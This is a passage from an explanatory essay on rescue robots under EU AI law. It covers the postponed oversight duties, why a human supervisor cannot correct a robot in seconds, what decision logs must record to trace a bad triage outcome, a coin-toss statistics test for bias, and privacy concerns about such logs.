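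These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including dispatch and triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a European rescue service that wants these safeguards will have to require them in its contracts.

Human oversight is the hardest duty to fulfil in a rescue. If the robot has eight seconds to act, a supervisor who needs ten to understand the situation cannot correct it in time. People can make useful decisions earlier, when they approve the rule, the thresholds and the conditions in which the robot may act alone. It is fair to hold the authority that approved the rule responsible for its consequences, and the manufacturer responsible if the robot fails to follow it. Responsibility is harder to assign when software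 is matched to a medic's priorities, because a bad choice might come from those priorities, from a faulty measurement of them or from the model's ratings of the options.

Investigators can use a log to tell these causes apart. Suppose the robot at the flooded underpass goes to B, and D and E drown. The robot may have underestimated D's and E's gains, its rule may compare people one at a time, a lottery may have picked B, or an operator may have overruled the program. All four look the same from outside, so the log needs to include the measurements, the estimated gains for each person, the version of the rule, any random draw and any human command, each with the time. If a language model was involved, the log also needs its exact prompt and ratings. The model's written reasons are weaker evidence because, as *MOREBENCH* notes, outsiders tend to see a generated summary of a commercial model's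 reasoning.

A single log rarely reveals bias. Suppose a robot is meant to toss a fair coin whenever an older and a younger person tie. If the younger person wins 12 of 20 ties, that is no reason for suspicion, because a fair coin would favor the younger person at least that often about 25% of the time. If the younger person wins 60 of 100, the chance falls to about 3%. One city may not see 100 such ties in decades, so services would have to pool their records, including those from simulations.

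Logs may contain images of dying people and estimates of their health, and a family may be distressed to learn that a program gave their daughter a rescue gain of 0.3. Services can restrict access to the logs and delete images after an investigation. But without a log, the family could not find out whether she died because of the rule, a faulty sensor or the order of names in a list.
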